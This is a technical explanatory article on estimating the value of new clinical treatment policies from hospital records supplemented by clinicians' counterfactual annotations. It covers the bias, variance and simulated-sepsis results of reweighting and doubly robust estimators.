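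Finally, the analyst applies importance weighting with $\pi_b^+$ in place of $\pi_b$:

$$\hat v_{\text{C-IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[w_i^{a_i}\rho^+(a_i\mid s_i)\,r_i+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_i}w_i^{\tilde a}\rho^+(\tilde a\mid s_i)\,g_i^{\tilde a}\Big],\qquad \rho^+(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b^+(a\mid s)}.$$

In the two-situation example, let the record from situation 1 put weight $\alpha$ on its real outcome and $1-\alpha$ on its annotation. The augmented behaviour policy then goes up with probability $\alpha$ and down with probability $1-\alpha$, and the record contributes

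$$\alpha\times\frac{0}{\alpha}\times1+(1-\alpha)\times\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\times1=1.$$

The record from situation 2 has no annotation, so its outcome keeps the full weight and contributes 0. The estimate is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, which is correct. Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives the same estimate.

The ratio $\rho^+$ has to use the average weight for the situation, not the weight in the individual record, as another of Tang and Wiens's examples shows. It has one situation, every reward is 1, and the old policy went up both times. One record has an annotation for going down, and the analyst gives 0.8 of its weight to up and 0.2 to down. The other has no annotation, so all its weight goes to up. The average weight on down is therefore 0.1. For a new policy that always goes down, the first record contributes 0.2 × (1/0.1) × 1 = 2 and the second contributes 0, so the estimate is 1, the correct value.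 Dividing by the average gives the one annotation extra weight to compensate for the missing one. If the analyst had divided by the first record's own weight of 0.2, the contributions would have been 1 and 0 and the estimate 0.5.

### Equal weights

The formula becomes much simpler if every untaken action in every record has an annotation and all the weights are equal. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions, each weight is $1/|\mathcal A|$, and the augmented behaviour policy is

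$$\pi_b^+(a\mid s)=\sum_{\check a}\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\,\pi_b(\check a\mid s)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|},$$

because the old policy's probabilities add up to 1. So $\rho^+(a\mid s)=|\mathcal A|\,\pi_e(a\mid s)$, and multiplying by the weight leaves only $\pi_e(a\mid s)$:

$$\hat v_{\text{C*-IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)\,r_i+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_i}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s_i)\,g_i^{\tilde a}\Big].$$

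This is the definition of policy value, with the real outcome used for the action the staff took and annotations for the other actions. In the earlier example of a protocol that never gives 40 mEq, each patient's real outcome and annotation each have a weight of 0.5. The estimate averages 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is correct, whereas importance weighting alone gave 0.3.

The formula no longer contains the behaviour policy, which is an advantage in medicine, where analysts usually have to estimate that policy. The coefficients are never larger than 1, and the estimate stays within the range of the rewards and annotations, so an estimated success rate of 1.3 is impossible.

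This method needs a lot of annotation. With the five dose levels in Mandyam and colleagues' potassium task, each record needs four annotations, so 1,000 records need 4,000. If each took 14 minutes, as the estimates did for the cardiac arrest panel, that would be more than 900 hours of expert time. The hospital could skip any dose that the new rule would never give, since that dose's coefficient is zero. But annotators might then guess from their questions what the rule recommends, which was meant to be hidden from them to protect against confirmation bias.

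The formula also shows how much of the estimate depends on opinion. Suppose the new rule is deterministic and would change the dose for 40% of patients. The estimator uses only the real outcome for the 60% whose dose stays the same, and only the annotation for the recommended dose for the other 40%. The estimate for the patients whose treatment would change therefore rests entirely on annotations, even if similar patients did receive the recommended dose and had their outcomes recorded. Putting more weight on real outcomes would bring in that evidence, but the analyst would then need the behaviour policy again.

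Adding a reward model doesn't help either. Mandyam and colleagues prove that doubly robust estimators that use annotations in the importance-weighted correction give exactly the same estimate as the formula above when annotation is full and the weights are equal. The model's predictions are added once and subtracted once, so they cancel.

### When the estimate is right on average

Tang and Wiens prove that the reweighting estimator is unbiased for one-step decisions under two conditions:

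1. The annotations are right on average for each situation and action, so that $\mathbb E[g\mid s,a]=\bar R(s,a)$.
2. Every action that the new policy might take in a situation has either a record or an annotation there, so that $\pi_b^+(a\mid s)>0$ whenever $\pi_e(a\mid s)>0$.

The proof follows the weight that goes to one action, $\tilde a$, in one situation. The staff took action $a$ in a share $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ of the records, and those records put an average weight of $\bar W(\tilde a\mid s,a)$ on $\tilde a$. By the first condition, the outcomes and the annotations for $\tilde a$ both average $\bar R(s,\tilde a)$. The expected contribution is therefore

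$$\Big[\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\bar W(\tilde a\mid s,a)\Big]\frac{\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)}{\pi_b^+(\tilde a\mid s)}\,\bar R(s,\tilde a)=\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)\,\bar R(s,\tilde a),$$

because the sum in brackets is the definition of $\pi_b^+(\tilde a\mid s)$ and cancels with the denominator. Adding up over the actions gives the new policy's value in that situation. Since each record has a total weight of 1, the situations also keep their true shares.

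The proof assumes the weights are independent of the outcomes and annotations within each situation and recorded action. An analyst therefore can't give an annotation less weight for looking too optimistic. Annotators can also break this assumption, for example if they tend to skip a question when they think the other dose would have failed.

Annotations make coverage easier to satisfy. For example, annotations for a 40 mEq dose on some of the 20 mEq records are enough to evaluate a rule that gives 40 mEq. The estimator still sets rewards to zero for actions with neither records nor annotations, but there are fewer such actions. Tang and Wiens prove that, if the annotations are accurate and no rewards are negative, the bias gets smaller with each additional action covered that the new policy uses and that earns a positive reward.

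When rewards can be negative, adding an accurate annotation can make the estimate worse. Suppose a policy divides its choices equally between two untried actions, one worth +0.5 and the other −0.5. The policy's true value is 0, and an estimator with no information about either action happens to give 0. Adding an accurate annotation for the first action alone moves the estimate to 0.25.

### How much variance the annotations remove

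Annotations can also help when the records already cover the new policy, by reducing variance. With $\sigma^2(s,a)$ as the variance of real rewards, the variance of ordinary importance weighting is

$$N\,\text{Var}[\hat v_{\text{IS}}]=\text{Var}_s[V(s)]+\mathbb E_s\Big[\text{Var}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[\rho(a\mid s)\bar R(s,a)\big]\Big]+\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\sigma^2(s,a)\Big].$$

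The first term comes from the mix of situations that happen to be in the records, the second from which actions the staff happened to take, and the third from chance in the outcomes. For the equal-weight estimator, if annotations are right on average and scatter exactly as much as real rewards,

$$N\,\text{Var}[\hat v_{\text{C*-IS}}]=\text{Var}_s[V(s)]+\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)^2\,\sigma^2(s,a)\Big].$$

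The middle term disappears because each record now has a value for every action, so the staff's choice of action no longer adds variance. The last term is no longer divided by $\pi_b$, so rare actions no longer inflate it. The variance therefore cannot exceed that of ordinary importance weighting.

The difference can be very large. Take the earlier protocol that gave 40 mEq to 1% of patients, with a new rule that would give it to half:

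| Source of variance | Importance weighting | Equal-weight estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Which dose the staff gave | 15.6 | 0 |
| Chance in the outcomes | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Total, per record | 19.7 | 0.1 |
| RMSE with 100 records | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The new figure is lower than the RMSE of 0.05 from running the new rule on 100 patients. This is because a trial provides only one outcome per patient, while the calculation assumes that each patient has a real outcome and an annotation as informative as a second real outcome.

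The variance formula requires the annotations to be independent draws, but 100 annotations from one clinician all reflect the same beliefs about potassium. If clinicians' beliefs about 40 mEq are right on average but vary between clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.1, relying on a single clinician adds a typical error of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. That is larger than the RMSE in the table, and having that clinician annotate more records wouldn't reduce it.

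Annotations are no longer guaranteed to reduce variance if they vary more than real rewards, or if the weights differ between records of the same situation and action. The second problem arises whenever some annotations are missing, because a record without annotations must put all its weight on the real outcome. In the example with a single situation, one record contributed 2 and the other 0, although every reward was 1. Tang and Wiens's general formula has extra terms for this kind of variation, which together can add more variance than the annotations remove.

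Weights that are constant but unequal can also increase variance. Suppose the old rule gave 20 mEq to 90% of patients and 40 mEq to the rest, and the new rule would give 20 mEq to 95%. The rules are so similar that the records alone are nearly sufficient. If the analyst still puts almost all the weight on annotations, nearly all the information about 20 mEq comes from the 10% of patients who received 40 mEq, and the ratio for 20 mEq rises to almost 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5. In simulations, Tang and Wiens found that some weightings did worse than using no annotations, while equal weights consistently had lower variance than ordinary importance weighting when the records covered the new policy. They recommend equal weights as a good rule of thumb, though other weights are sometimes better.

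The choice of weights makes no difference if the old policy always took the same action and every record has the same set of weights, because the weights then cancel, as $\alpha$ did earlier. An appendix to the paper derives a variance that depends on the weights in this case, but only because the calculation leaves out a square on the importance ratio.

### Several decisions in a row

When a patient faces a series of decisions, the estimator works backwards from the last one. Let $\hat V_t$ be the estimated reward from step $t$ onwards, with $\hat V_{T+1}=0$ after the final step $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards, and $\gamma=1$ counts them all equally. At each step,

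$$\hat V_t=w_t^{a_t}\rho_t^+(a_t\mid s_t)\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}\big)+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_t}w_t^{\tilde a}\rho_t^+(\tilde a\mid s_t)\,g_t^{\tilde a},$$

and $\hat V_1$ is the patient's contribution to the average. With equal weights this becomes

$$\hat V_t=\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}\big)+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_t}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s_t)\,g_t^{\tilde a}.$$

Here each annotation $g_t^{\tilde a}$ is an estimate of all the reward still to come, not just the reward at step $t$.

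Suppose a patient received 20 mEq twice in one day and was in range after the first dose but not after the second, so the rewards were 1 and 0. At each decision, the new rule would give 20 mEq with probability 0.8 and 40 mEq with probability 0.2. An annotator estimates that 40 mEq at the second decision would have earned 0.6, and that 40 mEq at the first would have earned 1.3 over the whole day. With no discounting,

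$$\hat V_2=0.8\times0+0.2\times0.6=0.12,$$

$$\hat V_1=0.8\times(1+0.12)+0.2\times1.3=1.156.$$

Ordinary multi-step importance weighting, which Tang and Wiens use as their baseline, multiplies ratios that can be much greater than 1. The equal-weight version multiplies probabilities instead, so the weight on recorded rewards never exceeds 1 and shrinks over successive steps, with the remaining weight going to the annotations. If the new policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.8, the reward recorded at the tenth step gets a weight of only about 0.1.

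For example, if a deterministic policy agrees with the staff on a patient's first three decisions and disagrees on the fourth, the equal-weight estimate for that patient is $r_1+r_2+r_3+g_4$ without discounting. The annotation $g_4$ replaces everything that happened from the fourth decision onwards, and the estimator uses no other annotation for that patient. So in principle a hospital needs at most one annotation per patient to evaluate such a policy, at the first disagreement.

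The unbiasedness theorem extends to this setting if annotations match the new policy's expected future reward on average and coverage holds at every step. The proof applies the one-step argument to the last decision, then to each earlier decision in turn.

The weights have to add up to 1 at each decision, not just over the patient's whole stay. Tang and Wiens also tried making them add up to 1 only over the whole stay. They turned each annotation into a shortened patient history that ends at the annotated step, then divided one unit of weight among all of a patient's histories. Every patient still counts once at the start, but a history that ends at step 2 has no step 3, so this approach misrepresents how common the later situations are.

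### A test on simulated sepsis patients

Tang and Wiens tested the multi-step estimator on an existing simulator of patients with sepsis. Each simulated patient either has diabetes or doesn't, and has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step the policy decides whether to give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Patients go home if all their vital signs are normal and they are off treatment, and they die if three or more are abnormal. The reward is +1 for going home, −1 for dying, and 0 if the episode reaches 20 steps without either.

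The researchers generated 50 datasets of 1,000 episodes each. The behaviour policy followed the best possible policy, except that it acted at random 10% of the time. They estimated the values of 26 deterministic target policies: the best policy and 25 others that reversed its choice in 50 to 400 of the simulator's 1,440 states. About half were better than the behaviour policy and half were worse.

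In the ideal case, every untaken action at every step had an annotation equal to the target policy's true expected future reward. The table gives averages over the 50 datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the policies in the right order, and 0 means the estimated order is unrelated to the true one.

| Method | RMSE | Rank correlation | Correctly judged better or worse than the behaviour policy | Effective sample size |
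|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.596 | 76.5% | 77 |
| Annotations added as extra episodes | 0.128 | 0.089 | 50.0% | 207 |
| One unit of weight per patient | 0.097 | 0.420 | 64.3% | 301 |
| One unit of weight per decision | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% | 994 |

Adding perfect annotations as extra episodes gave worse results than using no annotations. It ranked the policies in almost random order, and was no better than chance at identifying whether a policy improved on the existing one. It wrongly rejected 78% of the policies that were at least as good as the existing one.

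The effective sample size nearly tripled as the estimates got worse, so it didn't help detect the problem. It isn't a useful check on the reweighting estimator either. For one-step decisions with equal weights, each record's coefficients add up to 1, so the effective sample size always equals the number of records, even if the annotations are completely wrong. In the simulator, it stayed at 994 when the researchers used annotations for the wrong policy.

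The comparison with no annotations also somewhat overstates the reweighting estimator's advantage. The figures in the first row combine two versions of importance weighting, one that divides by the number of episodes and one that divides by the sum of the weights. In the appendix, the first version alone had an RMSE of 0.079 and a rank correlation of 0.868. The reweighting estimator's error is about a sixth of that, not a ninth as the main results suggest.

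No human annotators took part in these experiments. In the ideal case, the annotations were the simulator's own answers, without the random variation of real outcomes, and there could be up to 20,000 of them for each policy in each dataset. The results are good evidence that the formula combines accurate annotations correctly and that the simpler methods do not, but they are not evidence that clinicians could supply such annotations. Tang and Wiens also ran the simulator with biased, noisy and missing annotations, which made the estimates less accurate, but they left studies with real experts to later work because of the cost.

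## What does systematic error in the judgements do to the estimate?

The proof that the reweighting estimator is unbiased assumes that annotations are right on average. If clinicians overrate a dose, part of their error passes into the estimate. The size of that part depends on how often staff already give that dose.

### The bias formula

The estimator learns about an action $a$ in situation $s$ from two kinds of record. Where the staff took $a$, it uses real outcomes, which average $\bar R(s,a)$. Where they did something else, it uses annotations, which average $\bar R(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a)$. The real outcomes carry a weight of $\bar W(a\mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$ out of a total of $\pi_b^+(a\mid s)$, so the share of the information that comes from annotations is

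$$\delta(s,a)=1-\frac{\bar W(a\mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi_b^+(a\mid s)}.$$

After importance weighting, the action's expected contribution to the estimate is

$$\pi_e(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\delta)\,\bar R+\delta\,(\bar R+\varepsilon)\Big]=\pi_e(a\mid s)\Big[\bar R(s,a)+\delta(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a)\Big].$$

The correct contribution is $\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\bar R(s,a)$. Adding up the excess over all actions and averaging over situations gives the formula that Tang and Wiens derive for one-step decisions:

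$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\delta(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a)\Big].$$

With equal weights and full annotation, $\bar W$ and $\pi_b^+$ both equal $1/|\mathcal A|$, so $\delta(s,a)=1-\pi_b(a\mid s)$.

Suppose a hospital gives 40 mEq of potassium to 10% of its patients, and a new rule would give it to all of them. The dose brings 60% of these patients into range, but clinicians on average expect 80%. The estimator uses real outcomes for the 10% who received 40 mEq and annotations for everyone else, so it converges to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78. The true value is 0.6, so an error of 0.2 in the judgements inflates the estimate by 0.18. If the hospital already gave the dose to 90% of patients, the same error would inflate the estimate by only 0.02. If it never gave the dose, the estimate would be too high by the full 0.2.

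Errors therefore affect the estimate most where the new policy departs most from current practice. Clinicians may also make their largest errors there. Mandyam and colleagues give uncommon treatments as an example of what clinicians might systematically overrate or underrate.

An analyst can reduce the bias by putting more weight on real outcomes. If there are only two doses and the real outcome gets 0.9 of the weight in each record, $\delta$ for 40 mEq falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the bias falls from 0.18 to 0.10. But each real 40 mEq outcome then counts five times as much as before, which brings back some of the variance that annotations were meant to remove. If the hospital has never given 40 mEq, $\delta$ is 1 whatever weights the analyst chooses.

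### Why more annotations do not help

The bias does not depend on the number of records. Random errors average out over many annotations, but a shared error stays the same size. The table continues the example, assuming each annotation is an independent yes-or-no answer.

| Number of records | RMSE, records only | RMSE, with overoptimistic annotations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
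| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

With 100 records, the biased annotations still improve the estimate, because importance weighting alone is so noisy. With more than about 170 records, the hospital would get a more accurate estimate without the annotations.

Annotating a larger share of the records can increase the bias, because annotations take weight away from real outcomes. If the hospital annotates a random 10% of its records and splits the weight equally wherever it has an annotation, the bias is 0.06. It rises to 0.15 if the hospital annotates half the records and to 0.18 if it annotates all of them.

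Mandyam and colleagues found a similar pattern in their potassium records, where two doubly robust estimators that use annotations in the importance-weighted correction still had large errors as the number of annotations grew. They prove that these estimators have the same bias as the reweighting estimator, so adding a reward model in this way does not help. With 100 annotations, the reweighting estimator had the largest error of the methods compared. A language model wrote the annotations, so the result shows what imperfect annotations can do, but not how good clinicians' annotations would be. In a simulator of phone messages that encourage people to walk, where the researchers could set the annotations' bias and scatter, the errors of these estimators grew in proportion to the bias and hardly changed with the scatter.

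Asking a different kind of annotator may help more than asking more of the same kind. If half the answers come from clinicians who overrate 40 mEq by 0.2 and half from clinicians who underrate it by 0.1, the average error is 0.05 and the bias in the example falls to 0.045. Xiang and colleagues study such mixtures for an estimator that uses annotations only in its reward model, and choose how many answers to collect from each source. This requires knowing each source's bias, which they estimated in one set of experiments from a pilot with 20 real rewards for every situation and action. A hospital can't get those rewards from its old records for a dose it has never given.

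### Errors that cancel and errors that change the choice

A hospital choosing between two new rules only needs the difference between their values to be right. If both rules give 40 mEq to the same patients and differ only in how they use doses that clinicians judge correctly, the error is the same for both and cancels in the difference.

Errors can also cancel within one rule but not within another. Suppose half of the patients have mildly low potassium and half have severely low potassium. Staff give 40 mEq to 10% of each group and 20 mEq to the rest. Clinicians judge 20 mEq correctly, but they overrate 40 mEq for mild cases and underrate it for severe ones:

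| Patients | 20 mEq, true success rate | 40 mEq, true success rate | 40 mEq, average annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Severe | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With equal weights and full annotation, three possible rules would get these estimates:

| New rule | True value | Bias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mEq for severe cases only | 0.725 | −0.09 | 0.635 |
| 40 mEq for everyone | 0.650 | 0 | 0.650 |
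| 40 mEq for mild cases only | 0.600 | +0.09 | 0.690 |

The estimates reverse the true ranking of the rules. Someone who checked the annotations for 40 mEq by averaging over all patients would find no error, because the overrating in one group cancels the underrating in the other. The errors cancel only for a rule that treats the two groups alike, and a new rule is often attractive because it treats them differently.

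Even an error that is the same for every dose and every patient can change the choice. If all annotations are too high by $e$, the formula becomes

$$\text{bias}=e\times\mathbb E_s\Big[1-\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is the probability that the new policy and the staff, choosing independently, would choose different actions. Annotations that are uniformly too high therefore favour the policy that departs more from what staff do. For example, if every annotation is 0.1 too high, the estimate for a rule that always gives a dose staff choose 80% of the time rises by 0.02, while the estimate for a rule that always gives a dose they choose 10% of the time rises by 0.09. If the second rule is really 5 percentage points worse than the first, it will look 2 points better.

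Bias usually cancels little or not at all when the hospital compares a new rule with its current practice. The average outcome in the records gives the value of current practice without annotations, so the bias in the new rule's estimate remains in the comparison.

### Imagining the wrong future

When a patient faces several decisions, small disagreements between the policy and the staff add up. For a policy that always recommends one action, the equal-weight estimator switches from recorded rewards to an annotation at the first disagreement. Suppose staff agree with the policy with probability $p$ at each of $T$ decisions, and annotators always overrate the remaining reward by $e$. The only patients without an error are those whose records agree all the way through, so the bias is

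$$e\,(1-p^T).$$

With 90% agreement, a single decision lets through 10% of the error, while ten decisions let through 65%.

Annotators can also make a mistake that doesn't arise in one-step decisions. The formula needs the future under the new policy, but Tang and Wiens expect clinicians to imagine current practice continuing. Even if they predict that future perfectly, their annotations contain an error of

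$$\varepsilon_t(s,\tilde a)=Q_t^{\pi_b}(s,\tilde a)-Q_t^{\pi_e}(s,\tilde a),$$

where $Q_t^{\pi}$ is the expected reward from step $t$ onwards if staff take action $\tilde a$ and then follow policy $\pi$.

Suppose a patient receives two doses in a day, with a reward of 1 each time the patient comes into range. For the first dose, staff give 40 mEq to 10% of patients, which works 70% of the time, and 20 mEq to the rest, which works 75% of the time. The second dose staff choose works 60% of the time. A new rule always starts with 40 mEq, but then chooses a second dose that works 90% of the time. The new rule is worth 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, and current practice is worth about 1.35.

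An annotator who considers 40 mEq as the first dose and imagines the usual second dose will answer 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Annotations of the second decision can still be correct, because no later care follows it. The estimate for the new rule is then 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.33, slightly below current practice. The hospital would reject a much better rule, because all of its benefit comes from a second dose the annotators weren't thinking about.

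In general, the equal-weight estimator with such annotations measures the value of a hybrid policy. After each action the hybrid takes under the new policy, it continues with that policy with probability $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ and otherwise switches permanently to current practice. It tends to switch sooner when the new policy's actions are rare in current practice. The estimator therefore tends to give a good new policy too little credit for its later decisions, and it credits a bad one with the better care staff give under current practice.

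It isn't certain that people imagine current practice. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives some indirect support for this, proposing that people who train a software agent through feedback judge each action against the agent's current policy. But *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) cites evidence that when people compare two short stretches of behaviour, their preferences depend on how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. Neither paper is about doctors predicting outcomes. If annotators imagine the best possible care after the action, they can only err upwards, and the error will be largest for policies that handle later decisions badly.

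### Correcting for the wrong future

Tang and Wiens propose a correction for annotations that assume current practice. The analyst first uses the records to build an approximate model of how patients' conditions change after each action and what rewards follow. The model then gives an estimate of the future reward under each policy, and the analyst subtracts the difference from the annotation:

$$\hat g_t^{\tilde a}=g_t^{\tilde a}-\Big[\hat Q_t^{\pi_b}(s,\tilde a)-\hat Q_t^{\pi_e}(s,\tilde a)\Big].$$

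In the two-dose example, suppose the model estimates that the second dose succeeds 60% of the time under current practice and 85% under the new rule. Subtracting the estimated gap of −0.25 raises the annotation from 1.3 to 1.55, close to the true 1.6.

The model's estimate of the immediate reward is the same under both policies and cancels out. What remains is

$$\hat Q_t^{\pi_b}(s,\tilde a)-\hat Q_t^{\pi_e}(s,\tilde a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,\tilde a)\Big[\hat V_{t+1}^{\pi_b}(s')-\hat V_{t+1}^{\pi_e}(s')\Big],$$

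where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the patient's next condition is $s'$, and $\hat V_{t+1}$ is the estimated reward from then on. The correction can therefore be useful even if the model misjudges the immediate effect on the reward. But it has to predict the patient's next condition and how well each policy would do from there.

Tang and Wiens apply the correction to an annotation only if the untaken action appears in the records for that situation, and otherwise leave the annotation as it is. The error therefore remains for a dose that the hospital has never given. The records must also cover the new policy's later actions, because the model has to estimate their effects.

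A model built from hospital records often has large gaps. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a widely used model of sepsis treatment with 713 patient states and 25 possible actions. Only 13% of the state-action combinations occurred often enough in the records for the model's makers to estimate their effects, so they had to fill in the rest by assumption. If rare treatments work like the average of the common ones in the same state, a policy that chooses treatments at random has a survival rate of 78%, about the same as the clinicians'. If rare treatments always lead to death, the random policy's survival rate is 1%. The second assumption is deliberately extreme, but the records can't rule out either one.

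A model's estimates can be wrong even for well-recorded treatments if it is fitted to too few patients. In one of Alif and colleagues' tests on simulated sepsis patients, a model fitted to 2,000 episodes gave policies from five learning methods higher average values (0.444 to 0.453) than those from a sixth (0.440). Their true values were lower than the sixth method's (0.364 to 0.422, against 0.431). All of these policies used only well-recorded actions, so the reversal came entirely from errors in estimating what those actions do. The correction relies on this kind of difference between two policies' values in a fitted model.

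The correction also assumes that the analyst knows which future the annotators had in mind. If the best possible second dose in the earlier example would work 95% of the time, and the annotators imagined that dose, their answer would be 1.65, which is nearly right. Correcting it with a perfect model, but as though they had imagined current practice, would raise it to 1.95. The correction does not remove other errors either, such as a mistaken belief about the immediate effect of 40 mEq.

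### Results on simulated sepsis patients

Tang and Wiens tested the correction in the sepsis simulator described earlier, again with an annotation for every untaken action. The first row gives results for the more accurate of the two versions of importance weighting.

| Future assumed in the annotations | RMSE | Rank correlation | Worse policies judged at least as good as current practice | Better policies wrongly rejected |
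|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.079 | 0.868 | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| New policy | 0.013 | 0.995 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Current practice | 0.070 | 0.961 | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Current practice, corrected | 0.028 | 0.979 | 4.2% | 14.1% |

Annotations based on the wrong future increased the RMSE more than fivefold, even though the simulator predicted that future exactly. The error was only slightly smaller than without annotations, and it was almost identical in all 50 datasets, as expected of a bias. The annotations were still useful for ranking the policies, because the hybrids that the estimator evaluated ranked in roughly the same order as the policies themselves.

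The uncorrected annotations were worst at catching bad policies. They passed 22.0% of the policies that were worse than current practice, or about 20% according to the breakdown in the paper's appendix, and this rate varied widely between datasets. They probably passed these policies because the simulated staff made the best choice about 95% of the time, so when a bad policy made a mistake, the annotation usually assumed that near-perfect care would follow.

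The correction reduced this rate to 4.2%, but it raised the share of better policies rejected from 8.2% to 14.1%. A hospital may accept this tradeoff, since approving a bad policy harms patients, while rejecting a good one leaves their care unchanged. The correction helped most with policies far from current practice, where the uncorrected errors were largest.

The conditions favoured the correction because there were only two actions, the behaviour policy sometimes took each one in every state, and the records described the patient's state completely. Real records often omit something important. When Alif and colleagues hid diabetes from a model of patients in a version of the same simulator, 43.7% of the policy comparisons that their method marked as settled were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the model included diabetes.

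Tang and Wiens also didn't report how well the fitted model would have done without any annotations. This matters because one can rewrite the corrected annotation as

$$\hat g_t^{\tilde a}=\hat Q_t^{\pi_e}(s,\tilde a)+\Big[g_t^{\tilde a}-\hat Q_t^{\pi_b}(s,\tilde a)\Big],$$

which is the model's own prediction for the new policy, adjusted by how far the annotator and the model disagree about current practice. If the model was already accurate, it could have produced much of the improvement by itself.

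## Can an estimator tolerate biased judgements?

The reweighting estimator carries annotators' errors into its estimate because it averages annotations with real outcomes as if both were equally reliable. An analyst can instead treat the annotations as a first guess and use real outcomes to correct it. The most robust of the three estimators in *CANDOR* (Mandyam et al., preprint 2024, published 2026) takes this approach. The correction works only for actions that staff have sometimes taken, and the analyst has to know how often they took them.

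### Three places to put the annotations

Annotations can go into the doubly robust estimator's reward model, its weighted correction or both, which gives three estimators:

| Estimator | Annotations help fit the reward model | Annotations count as outcomes in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model-only (DM⁺-IS) | Yes | No |
| Correction-only (DM-IS⁺) | No | Yes |
| Both (DM⁺-IS⁺) | Yes | Yes |

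With $\hat R^+$ as a reward model fitted to real rewards and annotations together, the reward-model-only estimator is

$$\hat v_{\text{DM}^+\text{-IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e)+\rho_i\big(r_i-\hat R^+(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The correction-only estimator uses an ordinary reward model $\hat R$, but takes its correction from the reweighting estimator:

$$\hat v_{\text{DM-IS}^+}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\hat R(s_i,\pi_e)+\sum_a w_i^a\,\rho^+(a\mid s_i)\big(c_i^a-\hat R(s_i,a)\big)\Big].$$

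Here $c_i^a$ is the real reward if $a$ is the action the staff took, and the annotation otherwise. Replacing $\hat R$ with $\hat R^+$ gives the third estimator.

In the simplest reward model, the prediction for an action in a given situation is the plain average of all the real rewards and annotations for it. With $n$ real rewards and $m$ annotations, the prediction is off by

$$B(s,a)=\frac{m}{n+m}\,\varepsilon(s,a)$$

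on average. If clinicians overrate a dose by 0.2 and supply nine tenths of the evidence about it, the model overrates it by 0.18.

The analyst doesn't have to split each record's weight when fitting this model, because the estimator averages the model's predictions over the real records only. Extra annotations for one kind of patient therefore can't make such patients look more common. Adding the annotations to the correction as extra records would bring back the pooling problem described earlier. When Mandyam and colleagues added them this way in a small simulated problem with two situations and perfect annotations, the RMSE was 0.317, almost all of it bias, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary doubly robust estimator without annotations.

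### How real outcomes cancel the error

The proof that the reward-model-only estimator is unbiased is short. Suppose the analyst fits the reward model to one set of records and annotations and computes the estimate on another set. The fitted model is then a fixed function with respect to the second set, and the proof holds however wrong the model is.

In situation $s$, staff take action $a$ with probability $\pi_b(a\mid s)$, and its real reward averages $\bar R(s,a)$. The average correction is therefore

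$$\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\big[\bar R(s,a)-\hat R^+(s,a)\big]=\bar R(s,\pi_e)-\hat R^+(s,\pi_e).$$

Adding the model's prediction, $\hat R^+(s,\pi_e)$, gives $\bar R(s,\pi_e)$, the new policy's true average reward in that situation. The model's error cancels whether it comes from biased annotations, too little data or a badly chosen formula.

In the previous section's example, a new rule would give every patient 40 mEq of potassium. Staff now give that dose to 10% of patients, and clinicians expect it to work for 80% when it actually works for 60%. With full annotation, the reward model predicts 0.78, the same as the reweighting estimator's result.

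One tenth of the records used for the estimate are real 40 mEq records. Each has a weight of 10, and their outcomes are on average 0.18 below the prediction. The average correction is 0.1 × 10 × (−0.18) = −0.18, which lowers the estimate to the true value of 0.60.

The proof needs no assumption about the annotators, so it also holds when several annotators make different errors. Xiang and colleagues extend the result to any number of annotation sources, as long as the annotations are independent of the records used for the estimate.

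However, the ordinary doubly robust estimator, which uses no annotations, is already unbiased under the same conditions. The theorem shows that using annotations in the reward model doesn't shift the average estimate, but not that it makes the estimate more accurate.

### Why the other two estimators keep the bias

In the other two estimators, the correction itself contains annotations. Recall that $\delta(s,a)$ is the share of the evidence about an action that comes from annotations. The "outcomes" in the correction then average $\bar R+\delta\varepsilon$ instead of $\bar R$, so the action's contribution to the estimate is

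$$\pi_e\hat R+\pi_e\big[\bar R+\delta\varepsilon-\hat R\big]=\pi_e\big[\bar R+\delta\varepsilon\big].$$

The reward model cancels but $\delta\varepsilon$ remains, so the bias is the same as the reweighting estimator's, whichever reward model the analyst uses. Even a perfect model doesn't help, because the correction moves its accurate prediction towards the annotators' inaccurate judgements. In the potassium example with equal weights, the correction-only estimator would average 0.78 even if it started from the right answer, 0.60.

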